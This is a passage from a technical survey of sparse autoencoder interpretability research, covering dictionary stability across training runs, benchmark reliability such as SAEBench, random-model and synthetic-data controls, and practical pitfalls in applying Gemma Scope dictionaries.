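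"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding latents from a wider one, a method called stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent added information that the narrow dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the narrow dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now counts it twice. Researchers can then replace the similar latents in the narrow dictionary with the new one instead of adding it alongside them.

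A dictionary for GPT-2 with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in a dictionary with 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smaller dictionary's average squared error rose from 2.70 when the "make sure" latent was inactive to 3.29 when it was active, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

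Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used similarity to predict which latents would add information. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries. A study that used 0.7 for both would therefore count some Gemma latents as new when Leask and colleagues would treat them as variants of existing ones.

Wider dictionaries can also combine concepts that narrower ones keep apart. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and it uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it uses only one latent for a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

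To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE described each direction using about four of its 2,304 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the parts' descriptions picked the original latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdowns are far from exact.

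Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is right for every task and advise trying several. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied two fairly small models and did not test the widest dictionaries in use.

### A good reconstruction can hide a different dictionary

The amount of training text affects the latents too, even when it barely changes the reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference version trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps and all other settings the same.

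The tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token. The table gives the results for a width of 16,384. A latent has an agreed counterpart if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same latent in the reference dictionary. It counts as a strict match if the encoder and decoder similarities also both exceed 0.7.

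| Training tokens | Agreed counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction improved much less over the same range. The score used here is the share of the model's predictive ability that a dictionary preserves, where 1 is perfect. For this model, BatchTopK dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.007 below the reference on average, and those trained on 50 million scored 0.002 below. Two dictionaries can therefore have almost the same score even when most of their latents differ by the strict test.

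Even the strict matches may make the latents look more reproducible than they are. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents from their ReLU dictionaries, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 latents, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started independently. The runs probably began from the same weights, so runs with different seeds might agree less.

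The study also includes a theorem that two such dictionaries must end up with the same latents if the training runs have the same goal, the sample of activations is large enough to represent the whole, training gets close to the best possible solution, and there is only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. More data can make the sample more representative, but it cannot make the best dictionary unique if the loss allows several. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

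Gemma Scope's dictionaries were trained on billions of tokens, so a shortage of data is probably not their main problem. It is a bigger concern for suites trained on far less text, such as the one trained only on programming. Such a suite may reconstruct activations well, but its individual latents might change considerably if it were trained on more text.

### Training dictionaries to be more stable

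Some researchers have tried to build agreement between runs into training. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) focuses on the relationship between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. If a single latent without biases reconstructs an activation x perfectly, then x = (w_enc · x) w_dec, so x is a multiple of w_dec. Substituting that multiple for x gives w_enc · w_dec = 1. In ordinary SAEs, this product is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others.

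Brzozowski and Chung, who also wrote *Ablating Archetypes*, force the product to be 1 for every latent. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this made TopK dictionaries with different seeds more similar throughout training and improved reconstruction. Users of an existing suite can calculate the product from the published weights. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, the product had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely each latent matched one in a larger dictionary. It might therefore help users quickly spot doubtful latents, but it wouldn't replace a second run.

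Another approach is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added such a penalty to TopK dictionaries for Pythia 70M. Among latents still in use after training, the share that met a strict matching test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most latents had collapsed to zero, leaving only 1,699 at k = 40, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. The number of shared latents would therefore have risen much less sharply, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary.

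Gerasimov and colleagues kept the training method unchanged and pooled the latents from several runs. They removed near-duplicates and used the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often to start a new dictionary. After a short period of further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Even four source runs were enough to select mostly reproducible latents, though training a whole suite four times would be expensive.

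### Useful descriptions or true features?

Paulo and Belrose treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up activation space, whereas Google DeepMind had hoped that an SAE would find the model's real features. Leask and colleagues recommend a similarly practical attitude to Paulo and Belrose's. On this view, two different dictionaries can both be good, just as a climate map and a soil map of the same country can both be useful.

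The distinction matters most for claims about what a model lacks. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie, which would require a complete dictionary. If about a third of the latents in one run appear in none of eight others, and wider dictionaries contain information that narrower ones lack, failing to find a deception latent in Gemma Scope is only weak evidence that Gemma has no concept of deception.

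The large group of stable latents is the best evidence for the more ambitious hope. These latents reappear from many starting points and account for most of what the dictionaries reconstruct. The group collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, so it seems to depend on something the model has learned.

Stability across runs does not prove that a latent is a true feature, because all the runs minimise the same loss and can all learn the same distortion if it lowers that loss. For example, separate runs might all learn a latent for blue squares from a model that represents colour and shape separately. Absorption also lowers the loss, so it could recur under any seed.

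An unstable latent may still reflect a real feature. Gerasimov and colleagues built all 100 features into their artificial data, including the 20 that lay in a plane. The dictionaries found the right plane but did not consistently recover the right directions within it.

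## Is there a known right answer to check a dictionary against?

Gerasimov and colleagues could check their dictionaries against features they had planted, but nobody has a list of the features in Gemma 2 or any other real language model. Gemma Scope's published scores measure how well each dictionary rebuilds activations and how many latents it uses, but not whether the latents are the right ones. Researchers have no agreed way to measure that, and Lieberum and colleagues list whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts at all as an open problem.

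Even a reconstruction score depends on the text used to measure it. When Lieberum and colleagues tested their dictionaries on different parts of the Pile, replacing activations with reconstructions did the least harm on mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect this is because the dictionaries were trained on mostly English text.

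A certified reference material has an assigned value that its producer established separately. Dictionaries have no comparable value, so researchers evaluate them with practical tests. They have also begun to check those tests, using random models and artificial data.

### The eight tests in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight tests because they considered reconstruction and sparsity necessary but not sufficient for judging a dictionary.

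| Test | What the researcher does | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces activations with their reconstructions | The model predicts text almost as well as before |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model label a latent, then predict from the label which passages activate it | The predictions are correct |
| Sparse probing | Trains a probe on the one, two or five latents that best separate texts with and without a concept | The probe classifies new texts correctly |
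| Feature absorption | Looks for words where a first-letter latent fails and other latents stand in for it | There are few such words |
| RAVEL | Copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | The model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French |
| Unlearning | Sets biology latents to negative values whenever they fire | The model fails biology questions but still answers others |
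| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trains a probe for profession on data where profession and gender go together, then sets the gender latents to zero | The probe gets better at recognising professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Trains one probe per class, then sets the latents for one class to zero | Only that class's probe gets worse |

The score for loss recovered is

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀).

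H_orig is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the reconstructions replace the original activations, and H₀ is its error when those activations are all set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10, the score is (2.2 − 10) / (2.0 − 10), or 0.975.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. On Gemma, better reconstruction often did not mean better test scores. Matryoshka dictionaries, which use nested groups of latents, reconstructed activations less well than TopK dictionaries but did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at ordinary sparsity levels. ReLU dictionaries had the worst reconstruction, but those with an L0 above 200 did best at sparse probing with a single latent.

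Width also had mixed effects. Going from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and label scores. But absorption got worse for every design, although only slightly for Matryoshka dictionaries. Most designs also got worse at SCR, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause. If a wide dictionary spreads a concept over 50 latents, a researcher who sets 20 of them to zero removes only part of the concept.

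The best L0 also depends on the test. Sparser dictionaries often had more interpretable latents, while denser ones did better on reconstruction, RAVEL, TPP and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggested an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They did not combine the eight results into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

Several of the tests need concepts with labelled examples, such as professions or the language of a text, and these concepts involve only a small fraction of a dictionary's latents. A poor score can also reflect the language model rather than the dictionary. For example, the advantage of Matryoshka dictionaries on SCR disappeared on Pythia 160M, possibly because such a small model represents the tested concepts only weakly.

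### How much do the scores vary by chance?

Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran each measure five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary (Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, width 65K), changing only the seed for the test's own random choices, such as which latents to label. Any difference between runs was therefore noise.

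If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, the scores of two dictionaries tested once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The table shows some of the results. The larger version of sparse probing uses the 113 tasks from the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
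| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents set to zero | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents set to zero | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On the TPP test in the last row, another dictionary would have to score almost twice as high as this one for a single comparison between them to be meaningful.

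Chanin also trained new dictionaries and tested them at intervals. With 500 latents set to zero, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. In another experiment, he trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the designs with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the best design differed from seed to seed. A single comparison of two similar dictionaries may therefore reflect the seed more than the design.

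### What does a high label score show?

After a language model has labelled a latent, a second model call, the judge, can check the label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to do this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In simulation, the judge uses the label to predict the latent's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, the judge picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, the researcher marks tokens in each passage, and the judge decides in which passages the marked tokens activate the latent. Simulation takes the most compute.

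In the results that Lieberum and colleagues published, simulation scores showed as little difference between JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries as the human ratings did.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a version of detection. GPT-4o-mini labeled each latent after seeing up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A separate GPT-4o-mini judge then classified 100 passages, half of which activated the latent. The score was the share it classified correctly.

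A high score on such a test shows that the label helps to predict where the latent fires, but an overly broad label can still score well because the passages that don't activate the latent are random. Suppose a latent fires only on "cello" and its label is "musical instruments". Few random passages mention any instrument, so the judge will rarely make a mistake.

The even split between the two kinds of passage also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in ordinary text. Suppose a label leads the judge to flag 90% of the passages that activate a latent and 10% of those that don't, for a score of 0.9. If only 1% of ordinary passages activate the latent, then in 10,000 of them the judge would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 990, so only about 8% of the flagged passages would activate the latent.

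### Dictionaries trained on random models

A label score should at least be higher for a trained model than for an untrained one. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeated.

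Researchers labelled 100 latents from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions of the model overlapped, while the control with random token vectors scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider for the smallest models. An earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues, on one-layer transformers, also found a clear gap.

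Latents in a random model can have accurate labels because the text itself has structure. Suppose a word's vector is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying x by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z as sparse as before. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random networks with nonlinear steps also kept or increased this kind of structure. A dictionary could therefore have a latent for the word "serendipitous" even if the model has learned nothing about the word's meaning.

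Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differed in how many tokens activated each latent. They measured this with entropy, which is 0 if all of a latent's activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents became more abstract. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The label scores did not show this difference because a latent for a single token is very easy to label. Agreement between seeds might also help distinguish trained models from random ones, since Gerasimov and colleagues' group of stable latents collapsed on a GPT-2 with random weights.

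The paper was originally called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its current title makes a narrower claim about the metrics. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture information that exists only in trained models. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant summarised replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers as saying that the results were valid but that the method used to write and score the labels could partly explain them. The participant was not very surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

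### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and instead kept part of each dictionary at or near its random starting values. They trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B under three restrictions. With a frozen decoder, the decoder kept its random directions throughout training while the encoder learned when to use them. With a frozen encoder, the encoder kept its random weights while the decoder learned its directions. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

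The soft-frozen dictionaries came close to normal ones on every test. With JumpReLU and an L0 of 160, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal dictionary. With BatchTopK, their average label score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal dictionaries, and their RAVEL scores matched or exceeded those of normal ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

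However, a soft-frozen direction isn't very random. If r is the random starting direction, training can move it to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, r is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training can choose u to give d a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. This isn't a precise match, but it leaves plenty of room for learning.

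The fully frozen versions are a stricter control, and they did clearly worse on some tests. The frozen decoder explained only 58% of the variance and the frozen encoder 60%. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal dictionaries. So these tests can detect that something is missing, although the random versions still do surprisingly well.

Sparse probing with one latent was much less sensitive to freezing. At an L0 of 225, the SAE with a frozen decoder and the normal SAE both scored 0.70, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Sparse probing uses only the latents' activations, which may explain the frozen-decoder score, since that SAE's encoder was trained normally. The frozen-encoder score is harder to explain, but Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. They describe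 their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

### Artificial data with planted features

Researchers who create the activations themselves know which features a dictionary should find. Korznikov and colleagues made each example by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

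When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, largely the most common ones. Some features were bound to be hard to find, because the rarest appeared only about once in 300,000 examples.

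Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with more of the structure they expect in language. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to trees. A child feature can appear only with its parent, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two children of the same parent can't appear together. Some features also tend to occur together, and a few are much more common than the rest. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because the researchers assume real models also have more features than any dictionary has latents.

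In this test, Matryoshka dictionaries matched the planted features best, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Their latents detected the features with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, while ordinary probes averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Matching Pursuit dictionaries, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the data best but matched the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the data even better and matched the features even less well, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps between directions.

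Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails under such favourable conditions has little chance of working on a real model. But success would not show that the design works on one. The planted features are all straight directions, which may not be true of every concept, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are related. The choice of synthetic data can also change which design does best. Matryoshka dictionaries did no better than BatchTopK or JumpReLU on Korznikov and colleagues' independent features, but they did best on the data with family trees.

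*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) shows how such a choice can reverse a result. A model's readout, its last step, turns activations into scores for possible outputs and can stretch some directions much more than others. Xiao and Wilson planted 16 features in eight dimensions, used a readout that stretched one direction 100 times as much as another, and trained SAEs on the data with and without the stretching.

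Removing the stretching raised the average similarity between learned and planted directions from 0.50 to 0.84 when the features had been planted before the stretching, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they had been planted in the stretched data. The readout was the same both times. In a real model, nobody knows which case applies, so a synthetic test can favour a method merely because the test's designers put the features where that method works best.

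Researchers can also use planted features to check the tests. Chanin created artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP and ran them on 35 dictionaries trained on the SynthSAEBench data. He then compared each test's ranking of the dictionaries with a ranking based on how closely their directions matched the planted ones. The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

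For sparse probing on features within the dictionaries' range, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. For TPP with ten latents it was −0.03, and for SCR it fell from 0.65 with ten latents to −0.64 with 500. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary directly from the planted features, but even with ten latents, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. He recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP. He could not check label scores or RAVEL this way because the artificial features have no meaning in language.

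Artificial data can therefore provide evidence about a training method or a test, but it can't be used to grade a dictionary already trained on Gemma. That would require a known right answer about Gemma itself.

### Models with a partly known answer

Board games come a little closer to providing a known right answer, because the moves so far determine where every piece is. Heap and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karvonen and others, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Label scores did not show this contrast for language. Heap and colleagues suggest that meaningful latents are easier to get from text without any learning, because a word or concept is usually rare in text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. We can tell from the board which facts a dictionary might find in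 the model, but not how the model represents them.

Researchers can also build small transformers that carry out a known procedure, then check whether a method finds the right parts. InterpBench, which Gupta and others released in 2024, is a set of partly artificial transformers for testing methods that find circuits, the parts of a model that work together on a task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider InterpBench not directly applicable to SAEs. A procedure with only a few variables would also contain little for a dictionary with thousands of latents to represent. And a small model built for one procedure differs from a large language model, which handles many tasks with the same weights.

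A third option is to train an ordinary language model to have a secret habit, such as recommending one airline whenever a user mentions travel, and then have people who don't know about the habit try to find it with a dictionary. The model would be far more realistic than artificial data. Success would show that the dictionary helped find that habit, but not whether the rest of the dictionary was right. A planted habit might also be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

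### Measuring neurons with a stated unit

A measurement can have a clear unit and a known amount of noise even if nobody knows the right answer. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tries to make such a measurement by reading a model's own MLP neurons, without training a second network. Wilam applied the method to Python constructs, such as the for loop, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small coding model.

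The method starts with a written description of the prompts. For a for loop, the description lists what can vary around the loop, including variable names, nesting, length and nearby statements. Wilam measured how common each variation was in 253,398 public Python files. A program then generated prompts with the variations at the same rates and recorded every choice. In set A, the word "for" begins a loop. In set B, it appears in another role, such as in a comment or as part of a name. Set C is ordinary Python code.

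For each neuron, Wilam subtracts the average activation on "for" in set B from the average in set A. Averaging reduces the influence of individual prompts. Subtracting removes the neuron's response to the word itself and should leave its response to the loop.

Some neurons vary much more than others, so Wilam divides each neuron's difference between sets A and B by its usual spread, measured on set C at the same kind of position in a prompt. If a neuron averages 1.4 in set A and 0.6 in set B, and its usual spread is 0.4, its score is (1.4 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 2. The scores of all 147,456 neurons make up the profile of the for loop.

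To measure the noise, Wilam generates the prompts twice and calculates a profile from each batch. If c is the cosine similarity between the two profiles, the noise unit is

d = √(2(1 − c)).

The median similarity was 0.986, which gives a noise unit of about 0.17. Two constructs whose profiles are 0.5 apart would differ by about three units. Both batches use the same eight basic versions of each construct and change only the surroundings, so d does not include differences between versions. Wilam estimates those separately by resampling the versions.

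Wilam runs nine checks before producing any results, and two of them determine whether to continue. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set. Neither should produce a meaningful profile. For the 31 constructs tested, the real profile was typically more than ten times as large as the 95th percentile of the profiles from these two checks.

The other seven checks limit what a researcher can claim. Changing the mix of prompts moved the profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units, so a profile is valid only for the mix that Wilam described. Another check revealed a flaw in the prompts. The frequency of each nearby statement was supposed to differ by at most 0.15 between sets A and B, but for eight constructs, including the for loop, the largest difference was between 0.19 and 0.68.

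The last step is to read the profile and compare it with profiles from other stages of training. Wilam records how strong the response is, how concentrated it is, and which 5% of neurons respond most. The similarity between two batches was only about 0.71 for an untrained model, clearly below the 0.98 or higher for every trained version. Wilam also set the top 5% of neurons to zero at places where Python's grammar determines the next token. In the model at the end of its main training, this raised the prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than setting the same number of random neurons to zero.

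Wilam's method also has no independent right answer to check its results against. It can show that a response is repeatable and depends on training, but not that "for loop" is one of the model's own concepts. The list of top neurons also changes if the researcher defines "the same kind of position" more loosely. Wilam has not yet repeated the work on a second model. The method can examine only concepts that somebody has already named, so Wilam sees SAEs as a complement that can suggest concepts to test.

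Researchers could try the same calculation on the latents of a published suite, but they would need a unit other than the usual spread. A latent that almost never fires on ordinary code has a spread close to zero, and dividing by it would produce enormous, unstable scores.

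## What do users still have to decide for themselves?

Suppose two research groups want to know whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B detects when a user is asking for medical advice. Both download Gemma Scope, look for a latent that fires on medical questions, and test whether changing it affects the model's answers. They use the same files, so different training runs can't explain any disagreement. But each group still has to choose a dictionary, decide how to run it, find a label it trusts, turn activations on single tokens into a finding about a whole text, and decide how strongly to change the latent. These choices can lead the groups to opposite conclusions.

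### Choosing a dictionary

Both groups read the residual stream at layer 20, near the middle of the model. For that layer, Gemma Scope has dictionaries of seven widths for the base model and two for the chat model, each at several levels of sparsity. Group A picks a narrow dictionary and finds one latent that fires on all kinds of medical questions. Group B picks a wide one, which has separate latents for doses, symptoms and pregnancy. If Group B follows only the symptoms latent, it may report that the model doesn't detect a question about doses.

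In their model card for the 4B chat model, McDougall and colleagues generally recommend a width of 64K or 256K and a "medium" L0 for Gemma Scope 2, but say the best choice may depend on the use. The sample code on the same card specifies a width of 16K, a "small" L0 and layer 12, which is not one of the four layers in the folder that the code uses for the 4B model. SAELens' *Usage Guide* also uses a width of 16K in all its Gemma examples. Anyone who starts from these examples will therefore get a narrower dictionary than Google recommends.

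L0 may matter even more. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that a dictionary with too low an L0 learns latents that mix concepts. Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy instead.

Suppose a model represents "doctor" and "hospital" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and half of the tokens that involve a doctor also involve a hospital. A dictionary can use only one latent per token. If it has a separate latent for each concept, it reconstructs "doctor" alone perfectly but misses one concept when both are present, for a squared error of 1. Its average error on these tokens is 0.5. If the doctor latent instead points halfway between the two directions, the dictionary reconstructs the pair perfectly and "doctor" alone with a squared error of 0.5. The average error is then 0.25, so training favours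 the mixed latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained dictionary had a squared reconstruction error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had 4.88, so a user who chose between them by this measure would reject the correct dictionary.

In tests on more than 100 detection tasks, dictionaries with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B performed best at an L0 of about 200. A quick search of Neuronpedia showed that L0 values below 100 were very common, and SAELens's "canonical" dictionaries have values close to 100.

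Users can run a rough check of L0 on the published weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine similarity over every pair of latents in a dictionary. This average rises sharply when L0 is too low, because mixed latents share components. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, which a computer can handle easily. However, the average is often nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one.

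The evidence for an L0 of 200 comes from detection tasks on two small models, so it may not apply to Gemma 2 9B or to other uses. McDougall and colleagues found that raising L0 had no significant effect on interpretability in Gemma 3 1B, which weakens the case for choosing a lower value to make latents easier to interpret. Group A could still reasonably choose an L0 of 50 and Group B an L0 of 200.

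### Choosing which tokens to count

A language model's input usually begins with a special start token, which can have very unusual activations. Lieberum and colleagues excluded start, end and padding tokens from both Gemma Scope's training data and its evaluation. Users who include the first token are therefore applying a sparse autoencoder to activations it was not trained to reconstruct.

In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi reported running a base-model dictionary for layer 20 on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The folder name gave an L0 of 68. On an 83-token text, 5,245 latents had an activation above 1 on the first token, while the other 82 tokens averaged about 105 such latents each. Including the first token raises the average to about 167. The usual definition of L0 counts every activation above zero, so the count would be higher still.

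Someone from Google replied that this was expected, because chat models generally have larger activations, so more latents fire. That may explain why the later tokens averaged 105 active latents instead of 68, but it seems more likely that the first token had 5,245 because it was absent from the training data.

Gemma Scope also has a dictionary trained on the chat model for the same layer and width. Using the base model's dictionary is still defensible. Lieberum and colleagues found that its reconstructions harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than those of a chat dictionary, though it did somewhat worse on fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Our two groups could justify different choices here too.

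Users have to decide how to treat the first token, because the SAELens documentation is inconsistent. One example calculates the average L0 over all positions, while another skips the first. The all-positions example uses random numbers instead of real activations, so including the first position doesn't matter there, but it would if someone reused the code on real text. The loading example for sparsify, EleutherAI's library, encodes every token of "Hello, world!" without mentioning special tokens.

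Users also have to decide whether to include the first token, which can change reconstruction scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the direction along which activations vary most accounts for 97% of the variance with the first token and 3% without it. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well can therefore have a much lower FVU when the first token is included. Dropping the first token doesn't always solve the problem. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without it.

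The same direction can distort a list of the most important latents. In new dictionaries for GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another training run. Many of them helped reconstruct the dominant direction. Users can exclude latents that partly point along this direction from their rankings without retraining anything. The distortion matters less for Gemma 2 9B, where 92% of the top 50 latents in the study's own dictionaries had a match.

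Users also have to decide whether to include chat markers when they average over a prompt. When Lieberum and colleagues trained the chat dictionaries, they skipped the tokens that open the user's turn, because these have much larger activations and are the same in every document. Two groups studying the same question may get different results if one averages over the whole formatted prompt and the other only over the user's words.

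The length of the test text can affect a dictionary's measured reconstruction error. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, this error is close to zero at the start of a text and rises quickly over the first few tokens. A group that tests a dictionary on short questions may therefore get a better score than one that uses long documents.

### Feeding the dictionary the right numbers

Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary on activations divided by a fixed number so that their mean squared length was 1. Before the release, they rescaled the weights so that users could feed in the model's raw activations. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 5 and no encoder bias, and a raw activation gives it a pre-activation of 8, so it fires. If a user divides the activation by 10 first, the pre-activation falls to 0.8 and the latent doesn't fire.

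The decoder bias can cause a similar error. During training, the Gemma Scope team subtracted this bias from each activation before encoding it:

W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec).

The right-hand side gives the same result without a separate subtraction because the bracketed term acts as a new encoder bias. The released Gemma Scope files use this version, while other dictionaries, such as those in *Sparse but Wrong*, keep the subtraction. If a user subtracts the bias again from a Gemma Scope input, every pre-activation shifts. For example, a latent with a threshold of 5 won't fire if the shift lowers its pre-activation from 6 to 4.

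Loading the language model can also change its activations. Many researchers use TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the inside of language models. Its standard loading function processes the model's weights, and the SAELens documentation warns that this "may break your SAE". One processing step takes each vector that the model writes to the residual stream and subtracts the average of its entries, so (4, 1, 1) becomes (2, −1, −1). The predictions of models such as GPT-2 stay the same because later layers subtract the average anyway, but a dictionary trained on (4, 1, 1) now receives (2, −1, −1). The documentation recommends a loading function that skips the processing, and its *training saes* page suggests turning off this step.

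Activations can also come from the wrong point in the model. The example in sparsify pairs dictionaries with the model's hidden states in order, and the first hidden state is the token embeddings, before any layer has run. If a release has no dictionary for the embeddings, each dictionary gets the activations of the layer before its own. The code still runs without an error because the vectors have the right length.

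SAELens has corrected mistakes of this kind. Safety's *Sae-lens*, a copy of the library's change history, lists a fix for "sae hook location" (the place where a dictionary attaches to the model) and another for the paths to Gemma 2 dictionaries. An update from the same period lets the library load separate scaling factors and build them into a dictionary's weights. The entries don't include how much any results changed, so someone who had used an earlier version would have to repeat the analysis to find out.

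Numerical precision seems less important. Lieberum and colleagues trained their dictionaries with 32-bit numbers and found a negligible effect on reconstruction when they ran both the dictionaries and the language model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. But that result is an average over many tokens, so individual latents close to their thresholds could still change.

### Which label to trust

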